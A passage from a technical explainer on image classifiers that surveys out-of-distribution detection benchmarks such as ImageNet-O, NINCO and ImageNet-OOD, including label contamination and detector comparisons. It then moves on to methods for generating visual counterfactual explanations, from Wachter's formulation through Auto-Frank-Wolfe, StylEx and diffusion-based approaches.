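The detector can reject the empty field, but any cut-off that accepts the cow on sand also accepts the horse. The network has no feature that separates horses from cows because training did not require one. Its reliance on grass makes the problem worse by lowering its confidence in the cow on sand, even though cows are one of its training classes.

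### How ImageNet-O was built

Earlier tests of out-of-distribution detectors for ImageNet used images from unrelated datasets, such as close-ups of textures, or synthetic blobs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a detector could identify some of these from local image statistics alone, without using any information about the object. They instead took their images from ImageNet-22K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, so the main difference should be the objects.

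They chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as the known classes. They then removed all the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-22K, ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining pictures and kept those it confidently assigned to a known class. This is adversarial filtration, as in ImageNet-A, but it selects pictures by the network's confidence because every label the network could give is wrong. Finally, they picked 2,000 clear pictures by hand. Some show things far from any ImageNet-1K class, such as the surface of the sun or the green crust on old copper.

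As with ImageNet-A, the result is weak evidence of how often a detector fails on unfamiliar objects in general, because ImageNet-O contains only ones that fooled one network.

### The 2021 results

Hendrycks and colleagues measured detection by AUPR, counting the unknown pictures as positives. The known pictures were ImageNet's validation pictures of the 200 classes, fifty per class, or 10,000 in all. A random detector's AUPR is about the share of unknown pictures,

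2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%.

The worst possible AUPR is 8.8 percent rather than zero. A detector would get this result if it scored every unknown picture as more familiar than every known one. All 10,000 known pictures would then rank ahead of the unknown ones, so precision at the k-th unknown picture would be k / (10,000 + k), and the AUPR is the average of these values over the 2,000 unknown pictures.

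| Network, scored with MSP | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 pretrained on Places365 | 14.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50 with Res2Net blocks | 19.5% |
| DeiT-small | 20.9% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 21.9% |
| ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

The plain ResNet-50 did slightly worse than chance. Even DeiT-base, a vision transformer with a very different design from the filtering network, scored only 8 points above chance.

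Other detectors didn't help. MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit instead of the largest probability, was slightly worse on average across more than ten networks. Adding a separate output that estimates confidence lowered the AUPR to 14.3 percent, and extra training on recognising rotated pictures left it at 16.2 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against testing networks trained on ImageNet-22K, because ImageNet-O's pictures come from that collection. A network that has learned the class "T. rex" from those pictures can name the object, which makes the test trivial. Yet the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K gained less than 6 points, probably because it was then trained again on ImageNet-1K. This left it with outputs for only the known classes, and MSP uses only those outputs. Detectors that use a network's internal features could benefit more from its pretraining.

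### Known objects among the unknown

A test like this assumes that none of its "unknown" pictures shows a known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this by hand for 400 random pictures from each dataset commonly used with ImageNet-1K. They left unclear cases out of the count.

| Dataset | Pictures showing an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
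| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the estimated share of faulty pictures in ImageNet-O is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. The estimate also treats all 1,000 classes as known, as most later papers do. The original test treated only 200 as known, so its share of faulty pictures may have been smaller.

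Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two causes of contamination. In *categorical* contamination, the supposedly unknown class is the same as a known class or part of one. For example, ImageNet-O has pictures labelled "pickle", and ImageNet-1K has the class "cucumber". In *incidental* contamination, the label is new, but the picture also contains a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife.

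The filter behind ImageNet-O probably increased the share of contaminated pictures, those that show a known class, much as ImageNet-A's filter increased the share of wrong labels. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 candidates are contaminated, and the ResNet-50 classifies 70 percent of these with high confidence but only 5 percent of the rest. The filter then keeps 140 contaminated pictures and 490 others, so the contaminated share rises from 2 to 22 percent. Choosing pictures by hand removes some of the contaminated ones, but only if the people choosing recognise every known class.

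Contamination puts a floor under the false positive rate. If c is the contaminated share, a the rate at which the detector accepts contaminated pictures and f its false positive rate on truly unknown ones, the measured rate is

c·a + (1 − c)·f.

Researchers usually set the cut-off so that the detector accepts 95 percent of known pictures. If it accepts the contaminated pictures at the same rate, its false positive rate on ImageNet-O is 19 percent (0.202 × 0.95) even when it makes no real mistakes (f = 0). The corresponding minimum on Places is 57 percent.

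The test also penalises better models when a known object appears in the background. A weak network may miss the object, give a low MSP and get credit for rejecting the picture. Bitterwolf and colleagues show this with a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown class, in front of oranges, a known class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which the test counted as a false positive. A ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a success.

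Contamination can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 20 percent of ImageNet-O's pictures are contaminated. A weak detector accepts 60 percent of the contaminated pictures and 30 percent of the truly unknown ones, while a stronger detector accepts 95 and 25 percent. The stronger detector makes fewer real mistakes, but its measured false positive rate is 39 percent, compared with 36 percent for the weaker one.

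When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their samples, false positive rates fell, in some cases by more than half. On Species, a vision transformer's rate fell by 26 percentage points with MSP and by 33 with a more complex detector.

However, contamination doesn't explain the very low scores of 2021. If 404 of the 2,000 pictures showed known classes, a detector that ranked every picture correctly would scatter those 404 among the 10,000 known pictures. Its AUPR would still be about 87 percent, far above the 24.8 percent that DeiT-base scored.

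### NINCO

To replace the contaminated sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They inspected every picture themselves, using a network's five best guesses as a reminder of what to look for, and dropped any that might show an object from an ImageNet class. They also excluded classes that might overlap with ImageNet's, such as the Sumatran orangutan. ImageNet's class "orangutan" could cover it, even though the class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species.

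NINCO's main measure is the false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate, averaged over the 64 classes. Besides MSP, the evaluation covered detectors that use the network's features. The best known is the Mahalanobis detector. It computes the average features μ_c of each known class and scores a picture with features h by its distance from the nearest average,

S(x) = −min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

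The matrix Σ describes how features usually vary within a class, so a deviation adds more to the distance in a direction where training pictures vary little. The relative Mahalanobis detector also subtracts the distance from the average of all training pictures.

| Network | Pretraining | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% |
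| ViT-B | None | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 47.2% | 49.6% | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 64.7% | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 72.4% | 85.9% | 69.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 300 million web pictures | 63.2% | 87.4% | 68.7% |

The best combination, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector, accepted about half as many unknown pictures as the same network with MSP. But the same detector made ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B7 much worse, so a detector that works well with one network may not work well with another. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped in nearly every case, but the EfficientNet pretrained on far more pictures did poorly despite its higher ordinary accuracy.

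Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped about as much with the NINCO classes missing from that dataset as with those it contains. This suggests that the pretrained networks have better features in general, not just familiarity with some of the classes.

The false positive rate varied widely between classes. With the best combination, it was 98 percent for the Galápagos fur seal, which the network often classified as a sea lion, and 84 percent for donuts, which it classified as bagels. The seals can be told apart from sea lions, since a network with outputs for all of ImageNet-21K's classes labelled 92 percent of the same pictures "fur seal".

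Detectors that do well on photographs can also fail on simpler pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 synthetic tests, including plain black, white and grey images like those a broken camera might produce. A ConvNeXt without pretraining rejected all the plain images with MSP but accepted all of them with Mahalanobis. At least 21 of 26 networks failed several of the 17 tests when combined with Mahalanobis or relative Mahalanobis.

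### Detecting a new style instead of a new object

NINCO removes known objects, but most of its pictures come from outside ImageNet, so a detector could do well on it partly by detecting the different source. To avoid this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) went back to ImageNet-21K to build ImageNet-OOD, and cleaned the data more carefully than had been done for ImageNet-O. They removed every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the WordNet hierarchy. ImageNet-O still contains some of these, such as "pastry dough", although "dough" is a known class. They also removed all living things, which WordNet sorts inconsistently, and spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart by eye. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

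They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUC for six of the detectors.

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
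| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |

Several newer detectors beat MSP by 3 to 5 points on OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from a different collection, but no detector beat it by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from detecting covariate shift.

In the last column, the known pictures are paintings, sculptures and other renditions from ImageNet-R. A good detector of new classes would score above 50 percent, but every detector scored below that, which means it usually rated a rendition of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP was the least affected. To check whether this happened only because the renditions are further from ImageNet than the unknown photographs are, Yang and colleagues also compared groups at similar distances, as measured by a separate network. Energy, ViM and ReAct, another recent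 detector, still responded more strongly to the change in style than to the change in class.

A small change to an image can make ViM rate it much less familiar. ViM rated one photograph of an ostrich more familiar than 99 percent of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in, ViM rated it more familiar than only 62 percent, although the classifier still labeled it an ostrich with 98 percent confidence.

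They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so a detector has nothing to compare a picture with and should do no better than chance. The detectors did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently rated blurred pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, so part of their response to such changes doesn't depend on training.

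These results seem to conflict with NINCO's, where the right detector halved the error, but the networks differ. All 13 of Yang and colleagues' networks were convolutional and trained only on ImageNet-1K, whereas NINCO's largest gains came from pretrained vision transformers. Yang and colleagues also left out all animals and plants, which removed many of the hardest cases, such as the fur seal.

Whether a detector should flag a painting of a known object depends on the detector's purpose. If the purpose is to catch the classifier's mistakes, flagging the painting can be right, because the classifier is more likely to get it wrong. Yang and colleagues also tested detectors for this purpose, counting every misclassified picture as one to reject. MSP did best throughout. On ordinary ImageNet pictures and ImageNet-OOD together, its AUC was 86.9 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for MaxLogit.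 MaxLogit had done slightly better at finding new classes only because it gave higher scores to pictures of known classes that the classifier had misclassified.

### Whether detectors measure the right thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores and cleaner test sets can't solve the problem. Methods like MSP measure how unsure a classifier is about which known class to choose, and methods like Mahalanobis measure how unusual a picture's features are, but neither quantity is the probability that the picture shows something unknown. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs can be confident that an aeroplane is a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats.

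Bayes' rule makes the gap precise. For a picture x,

P(unknown | x) / P(known | x) = [p(x | unknown) / p(x | known)] × [P(unknown) / P(known)].

Training on known pictures can at best teach a model p(x | known), not p(x | unknown), and the probability that a picture is unknown depends on both. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which known values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unknown values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among known data, so a perfect model of that data would treat them alike. But if known and unknown values are equally common overall, the odds that a 2 is unknown are about 7 to 1, while the odds that a −2 is known are about 400 to 1.

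Their experiments look for this problem in real networks.

- *Missing features.* A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the known classes with an AUC of 53.7 percent, close to chance.
- *Irrelevant features.* Keeping only the directions that best separate ImageNet from a particular unknown set raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one unknown set made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing what the unknown pictures will be.
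- *Uncertainty about known pictures.* Many ImageNet pictures show several known classes, and a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. Detectors based on the logits separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUC of only about 60 percent.
- *Confidence about unknown pictures.* Across 14 networks and several unknown sets, detectors based on the logits had an average false positive rate of more than 60 percent.

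Li and colleagues also tested common remedies. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers improved the detection of most unknown classes, but it lowered accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than 10 points. Adding an extra class for "anything else" worked only for objects similar to that class's training examples. A network trained to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters. Averaging over many plausible sets of weights, as ensembles do, measures uncertainty that shrinks as the training set grows, even though unknown objects remain just as common.

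The argument from Bayes' rule is sound, but it applies to every detector built without knowledge of the unfamiliar objects it will encounter. It shows that no such detector is guaranteed to work, but experiments are needed to measure how often detectors fail in practice. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. In the example with dogs, training on a thousand classes would have favored learning features that aren't needed to distinguish only three.

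Some of the experimental evidence is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues illustrate confident mistakes with the "striped" class from Textures, on which all the logit-based detectors performed at about chance. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had singled out that class because its images often show zebras, and "zebra" is an ImageNet class, so some of the confident answers were probably correct.

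*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an extreme case of this kind in another benchmark, where the supposedly unknown set included a class that the network had been trained on. The AUC rose from 32.6 percent to 91.1 percent when a change of protocol removed the contamination. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, because contamination, unlike the mismatch they describe, can be fixed.

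Li and colleagues also estimate how much of the error no detector could remove. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown pictures, and called it an oracle because a real detector has no access to the unknown ones. Even with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on web pictures, the oracle's AUC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below 100. They call this error irreducible, but it's a limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might extract more from the same features.

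The oracle's scores may also be too high, because it trains and tests on pictures from the same unknown dataset. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect by fitting detectors on half of an unknown dataset and testing them on the other half, then repeating the test with detectors fitted only on other unknown datasets. The table shows the average AUCs when the known data is ImageNet or CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

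| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

A linear detector that used all the features looked almost perfect on ImageNet, but it lost about three quarters of its advantage over an unfitted detector when tested on an unknown dataset it hadn't seen. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than the unfitted detector. It had mostly learned to recognise the dataset, much as Torralba and Efros's classifier did in 2011. The gap between Li and colleagues' oracle and ordinary detectors therefore probably overstates how much a better detector could gain on objects from a new source.

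The same problem arises when researchers tune a detector on the kind of unfamiliar images they later test it on. Lee and Kang found that one common practice, choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, is safe.

### Detection scores in 2025 and 2026

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, used ImageNet-O to study networks that keep adjusting themselves to new pictures while in use. They applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to its pictures, so that known and unknown objects appeared in the same fog or noise. The adjustment methods struggled to classify the known objects while rejecting the unknown ones, and some pictures of unknown objects influenced their adjustments.

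Recent scores on ImageNet-O can look far better than those of 2021 because researchers compute them differently. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUPR of about 99 percent for CLIP. That figure makes sense only if the *known* pictures count as the positives. If these are ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, a detector that guesses at random would score about 50,000 / 52,000, or 96 percent. The false positive rates from the same experiment are easier to interpret.

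| Detector on CLIP ViT-B/16 | NINCO | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.1% | 81.6% | 79.1% |
| MSP (called MCM for CLIP) | 79.7% | 75.9% | 81.0% |
| MaxLogit | 79.4% | 77.2% | 75.9% |
| LogitGap | 76.8% | 72.4% | 76.4% |

Liang and colleagues' LogitGap method subtracts the average of the next-highest logits from the highest one. It improves on MSP by 3 to 5 points but still accepts about three quarters of ImageNet-O pictures. Contamination explains only a little of this. If a fifth of ImageNet-O shows known classes and LogitGap accepts 95 percent of those pictures, it still accepts about 67 percent of the truly unknown ones.

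CLIP had only the names of the known classes to work from in this test. Networks trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures do much better on NINCO. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined eight such networks with 21 detectors in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Their results imply a false positive rate of roughly 17 to 21 percent on NINCO for EVA-02 with its best detector. That is probably lower than the best result of 2023, although they chose the detector by its score on the test and may have averaged their results differently.

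Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. A recent relabelling of the 50,000 validation pictures had left 2,597 without any ImageNet class, either because the annotators were unsure or because they thought that none applied. Trained annotators then investigated each of these pictures, using reverse image search and a description from an AI model. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One of these, labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet, showed a small fish called a Denison barb. Another 962 showed one of the 1,000 classes, and 980 remained unclear. Even among the 474 pictures that the earlier annotators had declared to be outside ImageNet's classes, fewer than half were confirmed.

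On these 655 pictures, DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, had the lowest false positive rate of the eight networks, 64.4 percent, with a version of the relative Mahalanobis detector. EVA-02's rate was 3.8 times as high on these pictures as on NINCO.

The pictures are hard partly because more than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or species. The people who checked ImageNet's labels had also accepted the wrong labels for these pictures. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that the pictures come from the same collection process as the known ones, so a detector can't use a change of source to tell them apart. ImageNet's training pictures went through this process too and probably contain similar mistakes. This may make detection harder still, because a network trained on other fish labelled "electric ray" learns to classify them as electric rays.

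## How counterfactual images are generated

Test sets such as ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O reveal a classifier's mistakes, but not what in the picture caused them. A counterfactual explanation gives more direct evidence of the cause by describing a small change to an input that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people. In its example, a lender's program turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. The applicant can use this information without knowing how the program works.

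For an image classifier, a counterfactual is an image called a visual counterfactual explanation (VCE). If the classifier's prediction changes from "cow" to "camel" when only the ground changes from grass to sand, the classifier relies on the ground.

### The closest input with a different answer

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual x′ for an input x by solving

min over x′ of max over λ of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ].

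Here f(x′) is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between x and x′. The search changes only the input, not the model's weights. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises inputs far from x. Wachter and colleagues raise λ in stages until the output is close enough to y′. They repeat the search from several random starting points, which can produce several counterfactuals for one input.

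The result depends on which distance measure is used. In the earlier example of a network with three classes, the logits were 2G + A for cow and −2G + 2A for camel, where G stands for grass and A for the outline of a large animal. For a cow on grass, G and A are both 1. If the features can take any value, the network's answer changes to "camel" once A is more than 4G. The table shows the smallest change that reaches the boundary A = 4G under two distance measures.

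| Distance | Change in G | Change in A |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes (l1) | −0.75 | 0 |
| Straight-line distance (l2) | −0.71 | +0.18 |

Both show that grass matters most, but the l1 answer is easier to read because it changes one feature. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend a version of l1 that divides each feature's change by how much that feature usually varies.

The l1 answer leaves A unchanged even though the network uses it, so a counterfactual can't show that a feature is irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues make this point about race. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depends on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race had no effect.

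### Why the same search produces adversarial examples

Even when a model has only a few inputs, the closest counterfactual may contain impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race (coded as 0 or 1). The search for counterfactuals returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race until they restricted race to 0 and 1.

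No such simple rule separates possible photographs from impossible ones. A typical input to an ImageNet classifier has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose that moving one of these across its whole range shifts the gap between two logits by only 0.001. Moving all of them by the usual adversarial limit of 4 steps out of 255, each in the direction that favours the target class, then shifts the gap by

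150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 = 2.4.

This is enough to change the classifier's label for a cow image from "cow" to "sheep" when the logits are 3 for "cow" and 1 for "sheep". The search for the closest image with a different label has found an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues recognised that searching for counterfactuals and searching for adversarial examples are the same problem, and concluded that counterfactuals for images would be unreliable until researchers could describe what real images look like.

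Researchers have mainly avoided this either by explaining an adversarially robust classifier, so that the search has to make visible changes, or by searching only among pictures that an image generator can produce.

### Swapping regions between two photographs

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) combines features from two existing photographs instead of generating new pixels. The first is the photograph to explain, and the second is one that the network assigns to the target class. Partway through a convolutional network, each photograph is represented as a grid of cells, and each cell holds the features of one region. The method copies as few cells as it can from the second grid into the first to change the network's prediction to the target class.

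Testing every combination would take too long, so the method makes one swap at a time. It tries every pair of cells, keeps the swap that most raises the target's probability, and repeats. With a 7 × 7 grid, each round tests 2,401 pairs (49 × 49). A faster version uses gradients instead, and on bird photographs it found the same solution about 80 percent of the time.

For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, the method picked out the beaks. Goyal and colleagues argue that such an explanation is faithful by design because it comes from the network, not from a separately trained explainer. However, the method swaps internal features, so for ordinary photographs the user sees two marked regions instead of a new picture. Each cell can also reflect a wide area of the photograph, so a "beak" cell may carry some information about the background.

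### Searching pixels with a robust classifier

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, took the first way out. They replaced λ, which is hard to interpret, with a fixed budget for the total change:

max over x of log p(k | x), with ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε and every colour value between 0 and 1.

Here x₀ is the original picture, k is the target class and ε is the budget. The result is the picture within the budget that the classifier most confidently assigns to k. A larger budget allows larger changes, and Boreiko and colleagues recommend letting users vary it.

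Their main classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which they trained further to resist changes measured in several ways. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the search raised confidence in the target class without adding any visible feature of that class, whereas on the robust network it had to add such features.

The robust network classifies 57.5 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.0 percent for the standard network. Few people would choose to use the network that its counterfactuals explain, so any shortcut they reveal needs to be checked on other classifiers.

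### Why the norm matters

The budget uses the l_p norm of the change δ,

‖δ‖_p = (Σ_i |δ_i|^p)^(1/p).

If each pixel is one number and the changes to a picture add up to 1, one pixel could change by 1, or 100 pixels could each change by 0.01.

| Norm | Cost on one pixel | Cost spread over 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 1 |
| l1.5 | 1 | 0.215 |
| l2 | 1 | 0.1 |

Changing each of 100 pixels by 0.01 gives a distance of 1 under the l1 norm, (100 × 0.01^1.5)^(1/1.5) ≈ 0.22 under l1.5, and 0.1 under l2. For a given limit on l2 distance, the search for a counterfactual can make ten times as much total change by spreading it evenly over 100 pixels as by changing one, so l2 favours diffuse changes. Boreiko and colleagues found that l2 counterfactuals changed the whole image, including background unrelated to the object. The l1 norm allows the same total change however it is spread, so the search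 concentrates on the most influential pixels and can push them to unnatural colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose l1.5 as a compromise.

Let w_i be the gradient of the target's log probability with respect to colour value i. If the log probability were linear and the colours had no limits, the size of the best change to value i under the lp norm would be proportional to |w_i|^(1/(p−1)), which is |w_i| for l2 and |w_i|² for l1.5. A value with a tenth of the influence of another would therefore get a tenth of its change under l2 but only a hundredth under l1.5.

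### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

The usual way to search within a budget is to step along the gradient and, if the result is outside the budget, project it onto the budget by moving it to the nearest allowed image. This projection is quick to compute for l1 and l2, but no efficient method exists for l1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the allowed set. Each round k has three steps.

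1. Compute the gradient g_k of the log probability at the current picture x_k.
2. Find the allowed picture s_k that would be best if the log probability were linear with this gradient, which means maximising the sum of s_i · g_{k,i} over all colour values i.
3. Move part of the way there: x_{k+1} = (1 − γ_k) · x_k + γ_k · s_k, with γ_k between 0 and 1.

The allowed pictures form a convex set, so every point on a line between two of them is also allowed. The new picture lies on the line between x_k and s_k, so it needs no projection.

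The second step has an exact solution. Measured from x₀, the change to colour value i has the same sign as w_i, the gradient at that value, and its size is

min{ r_i, (|w_i| / pμ)^(1/(p−1)) },

where r_i is the room left before the value reaches 0 or 1, and μ is a single number that keeps the total within the budget. Earlier attacks based on Frank-Wolfe ignored the colour limits in this step and cut off the excess afterwards, which can leave part of the budget unused.

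The "Auto" in Auto-Frank-Wolfe refers to the step size, γ_k = M / (2 + √k), where the algorithm adjusts M during the search. Boreiko and colleagues compared Auto-Frank-Wolfe with versions using many fixed and shrinking step sizes on ImageNet. Auto-Frank-Wolfe reached the highest average log probability with 75 rounds, the number they used elsewhere, and came second with 25 and 125.

### Measuring realism

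Boreiko and colleagues showed counterfactuals for 94 target images to 18 machine-learning researchers, who marked which counterfactuals fit each of three descriptions. The team also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID means a closer match.

| Measure | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
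| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |
| FID, starting from ordinary ImageNet pictures | 9.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| FID, starting from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O | 35.7 | 22.6 | 23.1 |

The advantage of l1.5 over l2 is small for realism and larger for subtlety, and the two show features of the target class about equally well. Participants called even the l1.5 pictures realistic less than 40 percent of the time. Some changes, such as turning a paddle into a bearskin hat, were too large for the budget.

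When the starting images are ordinary ImageNet photographs, a method that changed nothing would get the best FID score, because the photographs already look like ImageNet. Boreiko and colleagues therefore also started from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O images and aimed for the class that a group of classifiers predicted. These images are unlike ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a method has to make real changes to score well.

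### Searching the settings of a generator

The second solution limits the search to images that an image generator can produce. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones.

StylEx adds an encoder that compresses a photograph into a list of numbers. The generator rebuilds the photograph from this list and the classifier's output for the photograph. Training penalises a rebuilt picture if it differs from the original, if the discriminator recognises it as fake, or if the classifier's output for it differs from the output for the original. Without the last penalty, the generator could leave out a small detail that the classifier relies on.

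After training, StylEx searches the generator's internal style settings for those that individually change the classifier's output. Adjusting one of these settings for a given photograph shows which visible attribute it controls. One drawback is that the generator's training uses the classifier, so each new classifier needs a new generator.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Most later methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. The noisy version of a picture x₀ at step t is

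x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · noise,

where a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. To make a counterfactual, a program adds enough noise to remove the details of a photograph but keep its layout. It then removes the noise while steering the picture towards the target class y. Bayes' rule gives the direction:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t).

The first term comes from the diffusion model and moves the image towards realistic pictures, while the second comes from the classifier and moves it towards the target class. But ordinary classifiers are trained on clean pictures, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable.

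*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) describes two early solutions. DiME estimates a clean image at every step and gives it to the classifier. This takes about 1,800 steps per counterfactual. Diffusion visual counterfactual explanations (DVCE), which Augustin, Boreiko, Croce and Hein introduced in 2022, need only one pass. DVCE combines the classifier's gradient with a penalty for moving away from the original, and stabilises the direction with cone projection. It can explain ordinary classifiers, but it still needs a separate adversarially robust model trained on the same dataset.

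### DiG-IN

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) removed the need for a robust model by using Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose model that generates images from text. With a suitable sampling method, the image it generates depends only on the starting noise and the numerical codes for the text. The program can therefore compute how a small change to the noise or the codes would affect the classifier's output for the finished, noise-free image.

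1. An AI model writes a caption for the photograph, and the program finds starting noise and codes that make Stable Diffusion reproduce it.
2. The program replaces the class name in the caption, for example "dog" with "cat", and reuses the generator's record of which words affect which parts of the picture, to keep the layout.
3. A segmentation tool outlines the object, giving a mask S that is about 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.
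4. The program adjusts the noise and the codes to raise the classifier's probability for the target class without changing the background.

The last step maximises

log p(y | x) − w · ‖(1 − S) · (x − x₀)‖²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The full method adds a similar term for the generator's compressed version of the picture. It can't stop after the second step, because the classifier has played no part by then. The edited picture often gets a low probability for the target class and contains unnecessary changes.

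In a user study, participants compared DiG-IN with DVCE on randomly selected pictures.

| Judgement | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Changes mainly the object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Better of the two | 18.1% | 59.5% |

This version of DiG-IN is poorly suited to finding misleading backgrounds because the mask penalizes changes to the background, even if the classifier relies on something there, such as grass. To study backgrounds, Augustin and colleagues reverse the mask. They hold the object nearly constant, strengthen or weaken one of the classifier's internal features, and see what appears or disappears around the object.

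### Faster, more local and more separate edits

Diffusion counterfactuals are slow to generate, alter parts of the picture that should stay the same, and often change several attributes at once. Methods from 2026 address these three weaknesses. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first two. Its method runs in a generator's compressed representation of the picture, where each step takes less computation. On 1,000 face photographs, it was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, and 58.1 times as fast as DiME.

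Zeng and colleagues found that the generator's direction v and the classifier's direction u often oppose each other. CLEAR splits u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it. It keeps the second part in full and, when the two directions conflict, reduces the first by the fraction

β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, up to a maximum of 1.

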